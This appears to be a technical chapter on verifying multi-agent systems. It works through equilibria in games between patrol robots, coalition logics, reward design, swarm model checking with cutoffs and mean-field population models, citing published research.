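Suppose two robots decide once, at the same time, whether to charge or patrol. Patrolling pays 1. Charging pays 2 if the other robot patrols, but if both charge, the site is empty and neither earns anything. Robot 1's payoff comes first:

| | Robot 2 charges | Robot 2 patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 charges | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Robot 1 patrols | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The robots are not in equilibrium if both patrol, since either can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by charging, or if both charge, since either can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by patrolling. The two outcomes in which exactly one robot charges are equilibria, because either robot would lose 1 by switching. They are the only equilibria in deterministic (pure) strategies, and the site has a guard in both.

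There is a third equilibrium if the robots can randomise. Let q be the probability that robot 2 charges. Robot 1 earns 2(1 − q) on average by charging and 1 by patrolling. It will randomise only if these are equal, so q = 1/2. By symmetry, robot 1 also charges with probability 1/2. Both robots therefore charge with probability 1/4, in which case the property "the site has a guard" fails, although it holds in every pure equilibrium.

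Repeating the game changes the answer again, even without randomness. Each robot's payoff can then be its long-run average, called the mean payoff. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, prove a test for equilibria in such games. Roughly, a run can arise from an equilibrium if no agent could do better by departing from the run, since all the others would then work against that agent.

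If the robots repeat the states CP, PC, CC, each earns 2, 1 and 0 in some order, an average of 1 per step. If either departs from this pattern, the other charges for ever, and the robot that departed can then earn at most 1 per step. Neither gains by departing, so the pattern is an equilibrium, although it leaves the site empty at every third step. The threat is credible because a robot that charges for ever while the other patrols earns 2 per step. Strict turn-taking, CP and PC, is also an equilibrium and gives each robot an average of 1.5 per step. For the repeated game, the answer is therefore yes for E-Nash and no for A-Nash.

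### Computation, tools and missing equilibria

For goals written in LTL, Abate and colleagues report that Is-NE is PSPACE-complete, about as hard as ordinary LTL model checking. The other three problems are 2EXPTIME-complete in their basic model. They are harder because solving them requires considering all possible strategies, as in synthesis. The time required can grow roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion for n = 5.

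Simpler goals make E-Nash easier to solve. The problem is PSPACE-complete if every agent's goal has the form Gφ, where φ contains no temporal operators, or if the agents maximise mean payoffs and the global property is in LTL.

The tool EVE solves E-Nash and A-Nash by reducing them to parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph, and it can also output the agents' strategies. An extension of the model checker MCMAS lets the user write "an equilibrium exists" as a formula. Both work with abstract models whose rules and goals the engineer knows. Abate and colleagues name partial observation and agents that learn as open challenges. In one of their models, the problem is undecidable for three or more agents that each observe only some of the variables.

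The answer to A-Nash can also be yes simply because no equilibrium exists. Suppose robot 1's goal is to make the same first choice as robot 2, and robot 2's goal is to make the opposite choice. One of them always has a reason to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium, and every property holds "in all equilibria", including contradictory ones. Engineers should therefore check Non-Emptiness as well. If the robots can choose at random, this game does have an equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes that the time-limited probabilistic systems it studies always have a Nash equilibrium, but that the complexity of deciding whether one exists remains open for infinite runs.

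In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2026) examines the same problem when one agent's program is fixed and the others respond rationally. The problem arises for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies must remain an equilibrium after every possible history. In one mean-payoff game, the fixed agent always earns 0, but under the standard definition it is guaranteed more than 1, because no such equilibrium exists. Brice instead considers the responses that come as close as possible to an equilibrium. In the example, this means allowing each agent to forgo a gain of up to 1, which removes the false guarantee.

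For ordinary Nash equilibria, Brice shows that this kind of verification is coNP-complete with mean payoffs, so a short proof exists whenever the answer is no. The same problem is undecidable in energy games, where an agent must keep its energy from running out. A search will eventually find a bad equilibrium if there is one but may run for ever otherwise. The undecidability result depends on energy levels that can grow without limit, whereas a robot battery with a fixed number of charge levels keeps the model finite.

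### What a coalition can enforce

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), introduced by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, makes no assumption about what the other agents want. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in the coalition A have strategies that ensure φ whatever everyone else does. For the two robots,

⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G guarded

is true, because robot 1 can patrol for ever. If it must also keep recharging, the requirement becomes

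⟨⟨1⟩⟩ (G guarded ∧ GF charge₁)

which is false, because robot 2 may charge whenever robot 1 does. The formula becomes true if the coalition contains both robots, since they can take turns. (Combining temporal operators in this way requires the richer version ATL*.)

A true formula with a single robot in the brackets is a strong guarantee, because it holds even if the other robot is faulty or malicious. But it shows only what the coalition can do. Both robots together can guard the site for ever, but the equilibrium CP, PC, CC shows that they may have no individual reason to do so.

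Partial observation causes problems here, as it does in distributed synthesis. Checking ATL formulas is undecidable if agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. MCMAS avoids this by limiting the agents' memory.

### Stochastic games

Probabilistic model checking extends these questions to systems with random events. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) surveys the methods, most of which are available in the tool PRISM-games. A typical use is to compute the highest probability with which a coalition can reach a goal if all other agents try to prevent it.

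If the agents take turns, the tool computes the answer by value iteration. It assigns 1 to every goal state and 0 to every other state, then repeatedly updates the other states. A state's new value is the highest expected value among the available actions if the coalition moves there, or the lowest if an opponent does. The values converge to the required probabilities.

Randomness is useful when agents move simultaneously. Suppose a robot can watch one of two gates each night, and an intruder tries one of them. In a model where they take turns, the intruder always gets in if the robot chooses first and is always caught if the robot chooses second, which is unrealistic. When both choose at once, the robot's best strategy is to pick each gate with probability 1/2, which catches the intruder half the time. For such games, value iteration solves a small payoff table in every state.

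Parker describes applying the method to a randomised protocol for managing energy use among many participants. The analysis revealed weaknesses that appear when some participants behave selfishly, and a simple incentive scheme reduced the problem. Because the method covers every combination of choices in the model, it can reveal failures that simulation might miss. However, it does not scale easily to large systems.

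PRISM-games can also look for equilibria, but it needs a criterion for choosing among them. Social welfare selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the two-robot game, this is one of the pure equilibria, with a total of 3, whereas the mixed one has an expected total of 2. Social fairness minimises the difference between the agents' payoffs. Among this game's Nash equilibria, it selects the mixed one, in which each robot's expected payoff is 1. The site is then empty a quarter of the time, so a result that is fair to the robots can be bad for the site.

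A correlated equilibrium avoids this conflict with a public signal. If both robots see the same fair coin toss, robot 1 can charge on heads and robot 2 on tails. Each has an expected payoff of 1.5, the site always has a guard, and neither robot gains by ignoring the coin. Parker reports that correlated equilibria also take less computation to find.

### Strategies that survive errors in the model

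Engineers usually estimate probabilities from data, and a small error can invalidate a guarantee. The earlier team of three robots, each charging independently 20 per cent of the time, met a requirement of 99 per cent coverage. If each robot actually charges 25 per cent of the time, the site is empty 1.6 per cent of the time and the team no longer meets the requirement.

Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, study strategies that must work for every error up to a given size in the model's probabilities. In their example, two companies can each treat their wastewater or discharge it untreated into a river. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality at the next step is high or low with a probability of 50 per cent each. One company acting alone can therefore guarantee a 50 per cent chance of high quality.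 If each probability may be wrong by 5 percentage points, it can guarantee only 45 per cent, while the two companies together can still guarantee 95 per cent.

Whether errors are linked also matters, because an engineer who ignores the link may reject an adequate strategy. Suppose the chance of rising to high quality is 0.5 + x and the chance of then staying there is 0.75 − x, with the same unknown x between 0 and 0.25. The chance of both is (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which never falls below 0.375. If the two probabilities could each be wrong by 0.25 independently, the chance of both could be as low as 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

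Berthon and colleagues give each agent in the coalition a finite memory, because the problem is undecidable with unlimited memory. They show that the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP, when the coalition's strategies are deterministic and the errors are of limited size. The same bound holds for linked errors with a fixed number of unknowns, but the bound they prove for an arbitrary number is much higher. The results are theoretical, and Berthon and colleagues consider it too early to implement related techniques for multi-agent systems.

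### Rewards that agree with the team's aim

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer asked how a designer who can choose the agents' rewards should set them so that the agents serve the whole system while each pursues its own reward. They started from the fact that local improvements can hurt everyone. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the example of Braess' paradox, in which a new road lengthens every driver's journey.

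For example, suppose 40 robots cross a site by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that takes 45 minutes and a narrow corridor that takes as many minutes as there are robots using it. With 20 robots on each route, the trip takes 65 minutes. Then someone opens a shortcut that connects the two corridors and takes no time. A corridor takes at most 40 minutes, which is less than a wide road, so every robot uses both corridors and the trip takes 80 minutes. If one robot switched back to a wide road, its trip would take 85 minutes.

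Wolpert and Tumer call the measure of the whole system's success the world utility, G, and an agent's own reward its private utility. A system is factored if, with the other agents' actions fixed, a change in an agent's action raises its private utility exactly when it raises G. At the best possible joint action for G, no agent can raise G by changing its own action, so in a factored system none can raise its private utility either, and the joint action is a Nash equilibrium. According to *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), a factored system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, in which individual greed ruins a shared resource.

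Paying every agent G itself, a "team game", meets the condition but makes learning difficult. Suppose 100 robots each add 1 point to G by charging, and each of the others charges at random half the time. Their choices make G vary by about 5 points (one standard deviation), which hides the single point that a robot contributes. The difference reward removes most of this noise:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

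The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call this version the wonderful life utility, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant called the aristocrat utility, which compares an agent's action with its average action. This variant is even easier to learn from but harder to calculate. Both utilities require the designer to work out what G would have been in a situation that did not occur.

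For the two patrol robots, let G be 10 points for a guarded site plus 1 point for each robot that charges:

| Robot's action | Dᵢ if the other charges | Dᵢ if the other patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2 − 1 = 1 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| Patrol | 11 − 1 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

The pure equilibria are again those in which exactly one robot charges, and both equilibria reach the maximum of G = 11. The difference reward therefore makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but a worse, mixed equilibrium remains. If the other robot charges with probability q, patrolling gives an expected reward of 10q and charging gives 1, so a robot is indifferent when q = 1/10. When each robot charges with this probability, both charge at the same time with probability 1/100.

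### Changing rewards to remove bad equilibria

Equilibrium design adds rewards to the payoffs that agents already have. Altmann and colleagues adjusted rewards by hand, while Gutierrez and colleagues used an algorithm to search for suitable ones within a budget. A reward scheme specifies how much extra each agent receives in each state, and its cost is the sum of these amounts. This sum includes each reward only once, however often an agent collects it, so it does not measure what the designer would pay over time.

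Weak implementation is the problem of deciding whether some scheme within the budget makes a property hold in at least one equilibrium. In strong implementation, at least one equilibrium must exist and the property must hold in all of them. Both problems are PSPACE-complete for LTL properties. For GR(1), a restricted form of LTL built from "again and again" conditions, weak implementation is NP-complete and strong implementation is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

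Gutierrez and colleagues describe two robots that shuttle between opposite corners of a 3 × 2 grid. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff, and each arrival at a target corner adds 3. Each robot has two shortest routes, one through each middle square. Both routes average 1/2 per move and the payoffs include no penalty for meeting, so the robots may keep meeting in the same middle square. Adding 1 to the payoff for two moves on one of a robot's routes raises its average there to 1, so it takes that route in every equilibrium. A similar bonus steers the other robot through the other middle square, which removes the equilibria in which they meet.

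In the repeated patrol game, an even smaller change is enough. Robot 1 gets one extra point whenever it patrols while robot 2 charges, so it earns 2 whenever exactly one robot charges. Robot 1 could then earn 2 at every step against any deterministic program by predicting robot 2's moves and doing the opposite. It must therefore average 2, the most it can earn, in every equilibrium. This average would be lower if CC recurred regularly. If both robots have finite memory, their run eventually repeats, so CC must stop at some point, and from then on the site always has a guard.

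This establishes FG guarded but not Φ, which requires a guard from the start. No scheme of this kind can establish Φ in every equilibrium, because rewards based on long-run averages cannot deter a failure that happens only finitely many times. Inserting a single CC at the beginning of any equilibrium that satisfies Φ leaves the long-run averages and the threats against departures unchanged, so the result is still an equilibrium, but it violates Φ.

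### Whether the agents reach an equilibrium

All the results about equilibria assume that the agents are in one. When there are several equilibria, even well-informed agents may fail to reach any of them. If robot 1 expects the equilibrium in which it charges, and robot 2 expects the one in which robot 2 charges, both will charge and leave the site empty, although each is playing its part in a good equilibrium.

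Agents that adapt to each other may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose both robots start by patrolling in the original game, and each then chooses the best response to the other's last action. Both charge, because that is the best response to patrolling, and then both return to patrolling, because that is the best response to charging. They alternate between PP and CC forever, as in the synchronised run. If they revise their choices one at a time instead, they reach an equilibrium after a single revision.

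Randomness can also break the deadlock. Suppose each robot reconsiders with probability 1/2 at every step. From PP, exactly one robot switches with probability 1/2, and the pair then stays in a pure equilibrium. Otherwise, both switch or neither does, with probability 1/4 each. The robots settle after two steps on average. The probability p that they leave a site empty along the way satisfies p = 1/4 + p/4, so p = 1/3. A-Nash therefore has a positive answer for the single game in pure strategies, but robots that approach its equilibria in this way still violate Φ with probability 1/3.

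Nash equilibrium ignores the possibility that several agents change strategy together. Abate and colleagues describe an alternative, the core, which contains the outcomes where no group of agents has a joint strategy that would make all its members better off whatever the other agents do. The core applies where agents can make binding agreements, and it is never empty in the setting with LTL goals that Abate and colleagues study.

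The site's owner could avoid relying on the robots' goals by installing only one charging point, so that the two robots cannot charge at once. This works as long as a robot that finds the point occupied goes back on patrol instead of waiting beside it.

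## Proving a global property for any number of agents

A proof about three patrol robots may not apply when the owner adds a fourth. Model checking, an automatic search through all states of a model, checks a property for one team size at a time. Proving the property for every size at once requires other methods, which work only for certain kinds of agents.

### How a model checker searches

A model checker first combines the state machines of the agents and their environment into one. To check a safety property such as Φ, it visits every state that the team can reach and looks for CCC. To check a liveness property such as GF charge₁, it looks for a reachable loop in which robot 1 never charges. In a finite model, such a loop exists whenever the property fails. If the checker finds a violation, it prints the violating run as a counterexample. If it finds none, the property holds in every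 run of the model.

The search soon becomes impractical as the team grows, because n agents with s states each have up to sⁿ joint states. A robot that occupies one cell of a 5 × 5 grid, faces one of four directions and is in one of two modes has 5 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. Two such robots have up to 40,000 joint states, three have up to 8 million and ten have up to about 10²³. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

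### Two robots stay together, three may not

In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues specified a swarm that has to stay within radio contact. Its robots follow the alpha algorithm, in which a robot's neighbours are the other robots within its radio range. A robot normally moves forward. If it has fewer than α neighbours, it turns round and switches to "coherence" mode. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns left or right at random and returns to "forward" mode.

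Each robot has its own formula. The formula for the swarm joins these with "and" and lets only one robot act at a time. One desired emergent property is that, again and again, all robots have a neighbour at the same moment. The robots' formulas do not imply this, because they determine what a robot does when it acts but do not force it to act. For example, if two robots face north and robot 1 moves out of range and never acts again, robot 2 turns round and travels south for ever.

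Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked the algorithm with the model checker NuSMV. Their robots move on a square grid whose opposite edges join, with at most one robot on each square. A robot's radio reaches the eight squares around it, and one neighbour is enough for it to count as connected (α = 1). The property is GF connectedᵢ for every robot i. This is weaker than the earlier one, since the robots need not all be connected at the same moment. A swarm of four could also satisfy it after splitting into two pairs, but Dixon and colleagues checked only two and three robots:

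| Model | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots move one at a time | Fails, under 2 minutes | Fails, over an hour |
| All move at once | Holds, under 1 second | Fails, up to an hour or more |
| All move at once, radio reaches two squares | Holds, under 2 seconds | Fails, over an hour |
| All move at once, two neighbours required | Not applicable | Fails, under an hour |

The grids ranged from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 for two robots and from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 for three. In one three-robot counterexample, robots 1 and 2 travel north together while robot 3, beside them, starts moving south. Robot 3 loses contact after one step, turns round and follows the others. All three move at the same speed, so it stays two squares away from them for ever.

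The first row of the table covers three ways of taking turns, and its failures may reflect the model more than the behaviour of real robots. In one version, a robot can take hundreds of steps while another waits. Dixon and colleagues consider simultaneous movement more realistic for this algorithm. The failure with three robots is a known flaw in the algorithm, and they also observed it in a simulation.

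Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) reduced the number of states by recording positions relative to a reference instead of as fixed coordinates. On a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round, moving every robot by the same amount does not change the swarm's behaviour, so up to 25 states can become one. This helps when there are only a few robots, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

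### Flocks and ant colonies as ordinary programs

In *Modelling Flocks of Birds and Colonies of Ants from the Bottom Up*, De Nicola, Di Stefano and colleagues use verifiers built for ordinary software. They write local rules for each animal in an agent language called LAbS. A tool then translates the rules into one sequential program, which repeatedly selects an agent and runs its next action. Anything the rules leave open, such as which neighbour a bird looks at, becomes a variable that can take any permitted value. A bounded model checker turns all executions of the program over a chosen number of steps into a logical formula and searches for values that violate the property.

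De Nicola and colleagues' smallest example puts six ants on a bar with 12 positions. Ants turn round when they collide and fall off when they reach an end. The researchers first increased the number of steps until the checker confirmed that every ant must have fallen. They then checked pairs of events (collisions and falls) to see whether one always comes before the other. With 23 exhaustive checks, they obtained an order of events that closely matches one other researchers had worked out by hand. The result covers only one starting arrangement.

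In the second example, a short and a long path connect a nest to food. Each ant leaves a scent and prefers the path with more of it, but chooses freely if the difference is small. The property to check is that no ant is on the long path after a certain number of rounds. An exhaustive check showed that this can fail, because all the ants may take the long path on their first trip and leave no scent on the short one. De Nicola and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since real ants spread out at first. If ten ants each chose by tossing a fair coin, all would take the long path about once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers therefore ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with 10 to 25 ants. After 25 rounds, between 28.5 and 84 per cent of the runs satisfied the property, depending on the number of ants and how large a difference in scent the ants ignored.

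The largest example is a flock of 29 birds and one predator. Each bird steers towards where it expects another bird to be, avoids occupied squares and flees if the predator comes too close. The property is that after 600 steps, in which each of the 30 animals acts 20 times, no two birds are more than a distance k apart. De Nicola and colleagues used the model checker as a simulator by asking it to prove that the program never reaches step 600. The counterexample was a complete run of 600 steps, and a randomised solver produced a different run each time. The birds could regroup after the attack, but the share of successful runs fell sharply when k was small. A separate Python version with 100 birds regrouped in all ten of its runs. Neither result proves that the flock always regroups.

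De Nicola and colleagues report no run times for these examples. They assume every agent acts once per round and leave the user to decide whether the agents could really make the observations the rules require.

### Why no algorithm can cover every n

No finite number of such checks covers every team size, and Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, notes that the problem is undecidable in general. As with distributed synthesis, one can prove this by reduction from the halting problem, here using identical robots as counting tokens.

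Suppose a central controller runs a program that stores its data in two counters, A and B. Two counters are enough to compute anything a computer can. Each robot is either idle or represents one unit of A or of B. To add 1 to A, the controller tells an idle robot to represent a unit of A. To test whether A is zero, it issues a joint command that every robot can carry out except those representing A, so the command succeeds only if no robot represents A.

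A team of n robots can represent counters that add up to at most n, and it gets stuck if the program needs more. A large enough team will reach the end of the program if the program eventually stops, but no team will if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always decide whether "the controller never reaches the end" holds for every n would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Cutoffs

Some systems have a cutoff, a number c such that every formula in the chosen logic has the same truth value for c agents as for any larger number. The engineer then only has to check the systems with up to c agents.

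Not every system has a cutoff. If each robot may open a gate once, a team of n robots can open it up to n times. "The gate opens at most ten times" is then true for ten robots and false for eleven. A similar formula exists for every other limit, so no single cutoff c works for all of them. Kouvaros reports that systems without a cutoff often have impractical cycles like this, which can repeat a number of times that depends on the exact number of agents.

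Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, look for cutoffs in swarms whose robots are all copies of one template. A robot may act alone, together with the environment, or together with the environment and all the other robots. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the robots that the formula mentions and replace the others with a crowd. The crowd records which states of the template are occupied, but not by how many robots.
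2. Check the formula on this abstract model. If it holds there, it holds for every number of robots.
3. If it fails, look for a number c such that c real robots can match everything relevant that the abstract model does with c − 1 individual robots and a crowd. Further robots must also be unable to block a joint action. This c is a cutoff.
4. Check the real systems up to size c.

The third step is needed because the abstract model may contain runs that no real swarm can produce, but this step may never finish.

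Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, with all robots moving in step, and found a cutoff of 3 in about 9 minutes. Connectedness holds for two robots and fails for three, so it fails for every larger swarm. Extra robots don't help because they can all travel with the connected pair in the counterexample and leave the same robot behind. Checking three robots took 15 seconds and checking five took 197, while seven exceeded the time limit.

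Two reported details do not fit the model. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the threshold α as 2, but a robot in a swarm of two can have only one neighbour, so the results fit a threshold of 1. They also report 2.76 × 10³⁴ states for five robots, but the template allows each robot only about 4,000 states, which gives about 10¹⁸ combinations for five. The environment adds little because it mainly counts the robots on each square. Neither discrepancy affects the counterexample, which one can check by hand.

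### The patrol team at every size

Suppose the patrol team's token hangs on a hook. A robot takes the token when it leaves to charge and hangs it up again when it returns to its patrol. At most one of n robots is then charging, so at least n − 1 are patrolling. Φ therefore holds for every n ≥ 2 and fails only for n = 1. If the robots charge independently, all n may be away at once, so Φ fails for every n.

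The proof by hand takes two lines, but the procedure above cannot find it. Its formulas mention a fixed number of robots, so they cannot express "at least one of the n robots is patrolling". They can express that no two robots charge at once, which implies Φ for two or more robots:

For all different robots i and j: G ¬(chargeᵢ ∧ chargeⱼ)

The abstract model consists of robots 1 and 2 and a crowd. It permits the following run:

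1. A robot in the crowd takes the token and charges.
2. It returns and hangs up the token. Because the crowd has no record of how many robots were charging, the model allows for another that still is.
3. Robot 1 takes the token and charges.
4. The imaginary robot returns and hangs up a second token.
5. Robot 2 takes this token, and both robots are charging.

No real team can match this run, so the search for a cutoff never ends. An earlier method by the same researchers does suit the hook. According to Kouvaros, it finds a cutoff in time proportional to the size of the template if two conditions hold. The environment must never block a robot that is alone in the system, and each action a robot performs with the environment must be possible in only one of its states. The hook meets both conditions, because a robot can take the token only from a full hook and return it only to an empty one.

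Other forms of interaction have their own procedures. Kouvaros reports that a cutoff always exists if all agents act in step, and that there is also a complete method for agents that act separately and communicate only by broadcasts.

### The size at which a property begins to hold

A property may fail for small swarms and hold for all larger ones. Engineers then want to know the smallest number t such that the property holds for every swarm of at least t agents. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, concerns this question.

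An engineer can use a cutoff c to find t, the smallest swarm size at and above which the property holds. If the property fails at c, it fails for every larger swarm, so t does not exist. If it holds at c, the engineer checks c − 1, c − 2 and so on until it fails, and t is one more than that size. With a single charging token, for example, "at least five robots are always patrolling" begins to hold at t = 6. For the alpha algorithm, the cutoff result shows that no such t exists.

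However, this depends on how the model treats space. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's robots can share a square, and all start on the same one. If each square of a 5 × 5 grid holds at most one robot, as in the model that Dixon and colleagues used, a robot without neighbours needs eight empty squares around it, which leaves 16 for the others. With 18 or more robots, every robot always has a neighbour, whatever the algorithm, so connectedness holds for all sizes from 18 up to 25, when the grid is full. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method cannot handle collision avoidance because it assumes a finite environment.

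### Agents that join and leave

A proof for every n still assumes that n stays fixed during a run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) lets agents join and leave at any time, as long as only finitely many join in any one run. The verification problem for these systems is also undecidable. The undecidability proof again uses the number of agents as a counter, although counters can now drop at any time because agents can leave.

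The main idea is to turn an open system into a closed one by adding two states to the agent template, one for agents that have not yet joined and one for agents that have left for good. Every agent that will ever take part is then present from the beginning, so the question is again whether the property holds for an arbitrary but fixed number of agents.

This makes the problem decidable if an agent's next state depends on which actions the others perform, but not on how many perform them or which agents they are. The token example is outside this class because only one robot can succeed in taking the token. For such systems, Kouvaros and colleagues have a partial method based on cutoffs. A cutoff remains valid if a newcomer's first action can only be a joint action of the whole group, and that action puts the newcomer in the same state as an agent that was already active.

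One of their tests closely resembles the patrol team. Trains share a tunnel, and a controller shows a green light when the tunnel is empty and a red one when it is occupied. The tunnel corresponds to the charger and a green light to a full hook, so this is the token system. The tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, however many join or leave. It also showed that a red light does not always turn green again. Kouvaros and colleagues explain that a train may leave the system while it is in the tunnel, which corresponds to a patrol robot breaking down with the token. In the version of the model they print, a train may also stay in the tunnel forever, so the property could fail even if no train leaves the system. The model had 45 reachable states. The model for a second test, in which robots move along a track and must stop in a target area, had 1.49 million and took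 30 seconds to build.

Φ cannot hold in an open patrol team, because every robot might leave. An engineer can instead require a guard whenever at least two robots are present. The token ensures this if newcomers arrive on patrol and bring no token.

### Numbers of controlled and uncontrolled agents

De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, do not name individual agents. In their models, the next state depends only on how many agents perform each action, and the number of active agents may change at every step. They express conditions on these numbers in Presburger arithmetic, which can add and compare whole numbers, and an algorithm can decide whether any formula in it is true. If p robots patrol and c charge, the earlier requirement that at least 80 per cent patrol becomes 5p ≥ 4(p + c). The open systems above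 cannot express this requirement, because in them it matters only whether at least one agent performs an action.

A supervisor controls some of the agents, while the rest belong to the environment or to an opponent. The logic adapts ATL by putting the numbers of agents in the brackets instead of their names. The formula ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩φ means that C controlled agents have a joint strategy that ensures φ whatever N uncontrolled agents do. Either number can also be a variable quantified by "for all" or "there is".

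In their example, a fortress has three entrances and falls if attackers overcome all three on the same night. Entrance i can withstand any number of attackers if it has at least Mᵢ defenders. With fewer, it is lost if the attackers outnumber them. The formula

∀y ⟨⟨C, y⟩⟩ G ¬captured

means that C defenders can hold the fortress for ever against any number of attackers. It is true exactly when C is at least as large as the smallest Mᵢ, because the commander can then make one entrance impregnable. With fewer defenders, a large enough army can outnumber them at all three entrances.

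For the patrol team, the earlier formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G guarded becomes ∀y ⟨⟨1, y⟩⟩ G guarded, which is true for the same reason. But the logic cannot express the requirement that each robot recharge, because it cannot track an individual robot from one step to the next. De Masellis and Goranko check formulas by reducing them to statements of Presburger arithmetic, without looking for a cutoff.

### Different programs and learned behaviour

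All these methods require a description, given in advance, of how any additional agent will behave. Kouvaros describes extensions that allow several templates, for example for scouts and carriers in one swarm, with any number of robots of each type. Another extension computes the largest ratio of faulty to working agents that a swarm can tolerate. But if every new patrol robot comes from a different owner and runs its own program, no template describes the next one, so these methods cannot prove a property for every n.

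Systems of agents that contain neural networks are difficult to verify even when the number of agents is fixed. Kouvaros and his colleagues show that it is undecidable whether such a system can reach a given state. They therefore check only a limited number of steps, which can reveal an early failure but cannot prove Φ. Kouvaros lists systems with an unlimited number of such agents as future work.

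## Describing the population instead of the agents

Whether the site is ever empty depends only on how many robots are patrolling, so an engineer can check the requirement that it never be empty with a population model, which records only the number of agents in each state. Unlike a cutoff, which extends a result from small teams to large ones, a population model describes the large team directly.

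Suppose that the patrol robots switch between patrolling and charging at random, independently of each other. A patrolling robot leaves for its charger at a rate of 1 per hour, and a charging robot returns at a rate of 4 per hour, so on average a robot patrols for an hour and then charges for 15 minutes. The team is then a Markov chain, meaning that its current state alone determines the probabilities of what happens next.

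### When a count is enough

We can group the eight team states by n, the number of robots on patrol. The chain is lumpable for this grouping if all states in a group have the same total rate into every other group. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) notes that this condition, Dynkin's criterion, is necessary and sufficient.

The patrol team meets this condition. In CPP, PCP and PPC, two robots can leave and one can return, so each state has a total rate of 2 into the group n = 1 and of 4 into n = 3. In general, n falls by one at rate n and rises by one at rate 4(3 − n). These rates don't depend on which robots are where, so a model can track only the count and still be exact. For thirty robots, this model has 31 states instead of more than a billion.

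Counting how many robots are in each state helps less if each robot has many possible states. The ten grid robots, with 200 states each, had about 10²³ joint states, and counting reduces these to about 3.5 × 10¹⁶. Each set of counts can replace at most 3.6 million joint states, the number of ways to rearrange ten robots.

Now suppose robot 3 has an older battery and leaves its patrol at rate 2. In PPC, the robots on patrol leave at a total rate of 2, but in CPP they leave at a total rate of 3. Both states have n = 2, so n no longer determines what happens next. The engineer needs one count for the new robots and one for the old, which gives six states. If all three robots differ, each needs its own count, and the engineer is describing individual robots again.

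*Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012) draws the same conclusion for a class of social models. The more the agents differ, the finer the grouping must be, and without any symmetry one has to model every agent individually. This doesn't hold for every model. If the robots act independently, the state of robot 3 is a Markov chain by itself, however much the others differ from it, though we can't work out from that state how many robots are on patrol.

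A single count may also be insufficient to describe identical agents if it matters who their neighbours are. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) studies the voter model, in which an agent copies the opinion of another. Suppose four robots stand around a fence, and at each step a randomly chosen robot copies the activity of one of its two neighbours. Two robots patrol in both PPCC and PCPC. In PPCC, every robot has one neighbour doing the same activity and one doing the other, so the count changes with probability 1/2. In PCPC, both neighbours always differ from the robot, so the count is certain to change. A single count is enough again if a robot may copy any of the others with equal probability.

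### From counts to a differential equation

For a large team, even the counts are more detail than an engineer needs. Let x be the fraction of the robots on patrol. Robots leave at rate 1 from this fraction and return at rate 4 from the rest, so

dx/dt = 4(1 − x) − x = 4 − 5x

The fraction of robots on patrol, x, stops changing at 0.8. If all robots start on patrol, x(t) = 0.8 + 0.2e⁻⁵ᵗ, with t in hours, so x falls to 80.1 per cent after one hour.

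This equation is the mean-field limit, also called the fluid approximation. Thomas Kurtz proved the basic theorem about such limits in 1970. As stated in *Fluid Model Checking* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2012), the theorem is that for any finite time T and tolerance ε, the probability that the actual fraction ever differs from x(t) by more than ε before time T approaches 0 as the number of agents N grows.

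The theorem requires that the starting fractions converge, and that the rates grow in proportion to N and do not jump as the fractions change. Each event must also involve a fixed number of agents. A radio signal that recalls every robot at once violates this condition, because it can reduce x from 0.8 to 0 in a team of any size.

Random fluctuations around the limit are of order 1/√N. Once the team of patrol robots has settled, the standard deviation of the fraction is √(0.8 × 0.2/N) = 0.4/√N, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many robots.

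### Three, ten and a hundred robots

In the long run, each robot patrols with probability 0.8 independently of the others, which gives exact figures to compare with the limit:

| Robots | Standard deviation of the fraction | Fewer than 70% on patrol | Nobody on patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points | 49% of the time | 1 moment in 125 |
| 10 | 13 points | 12% of the time | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.6% of the time | 1 in 10⁷⁰ |

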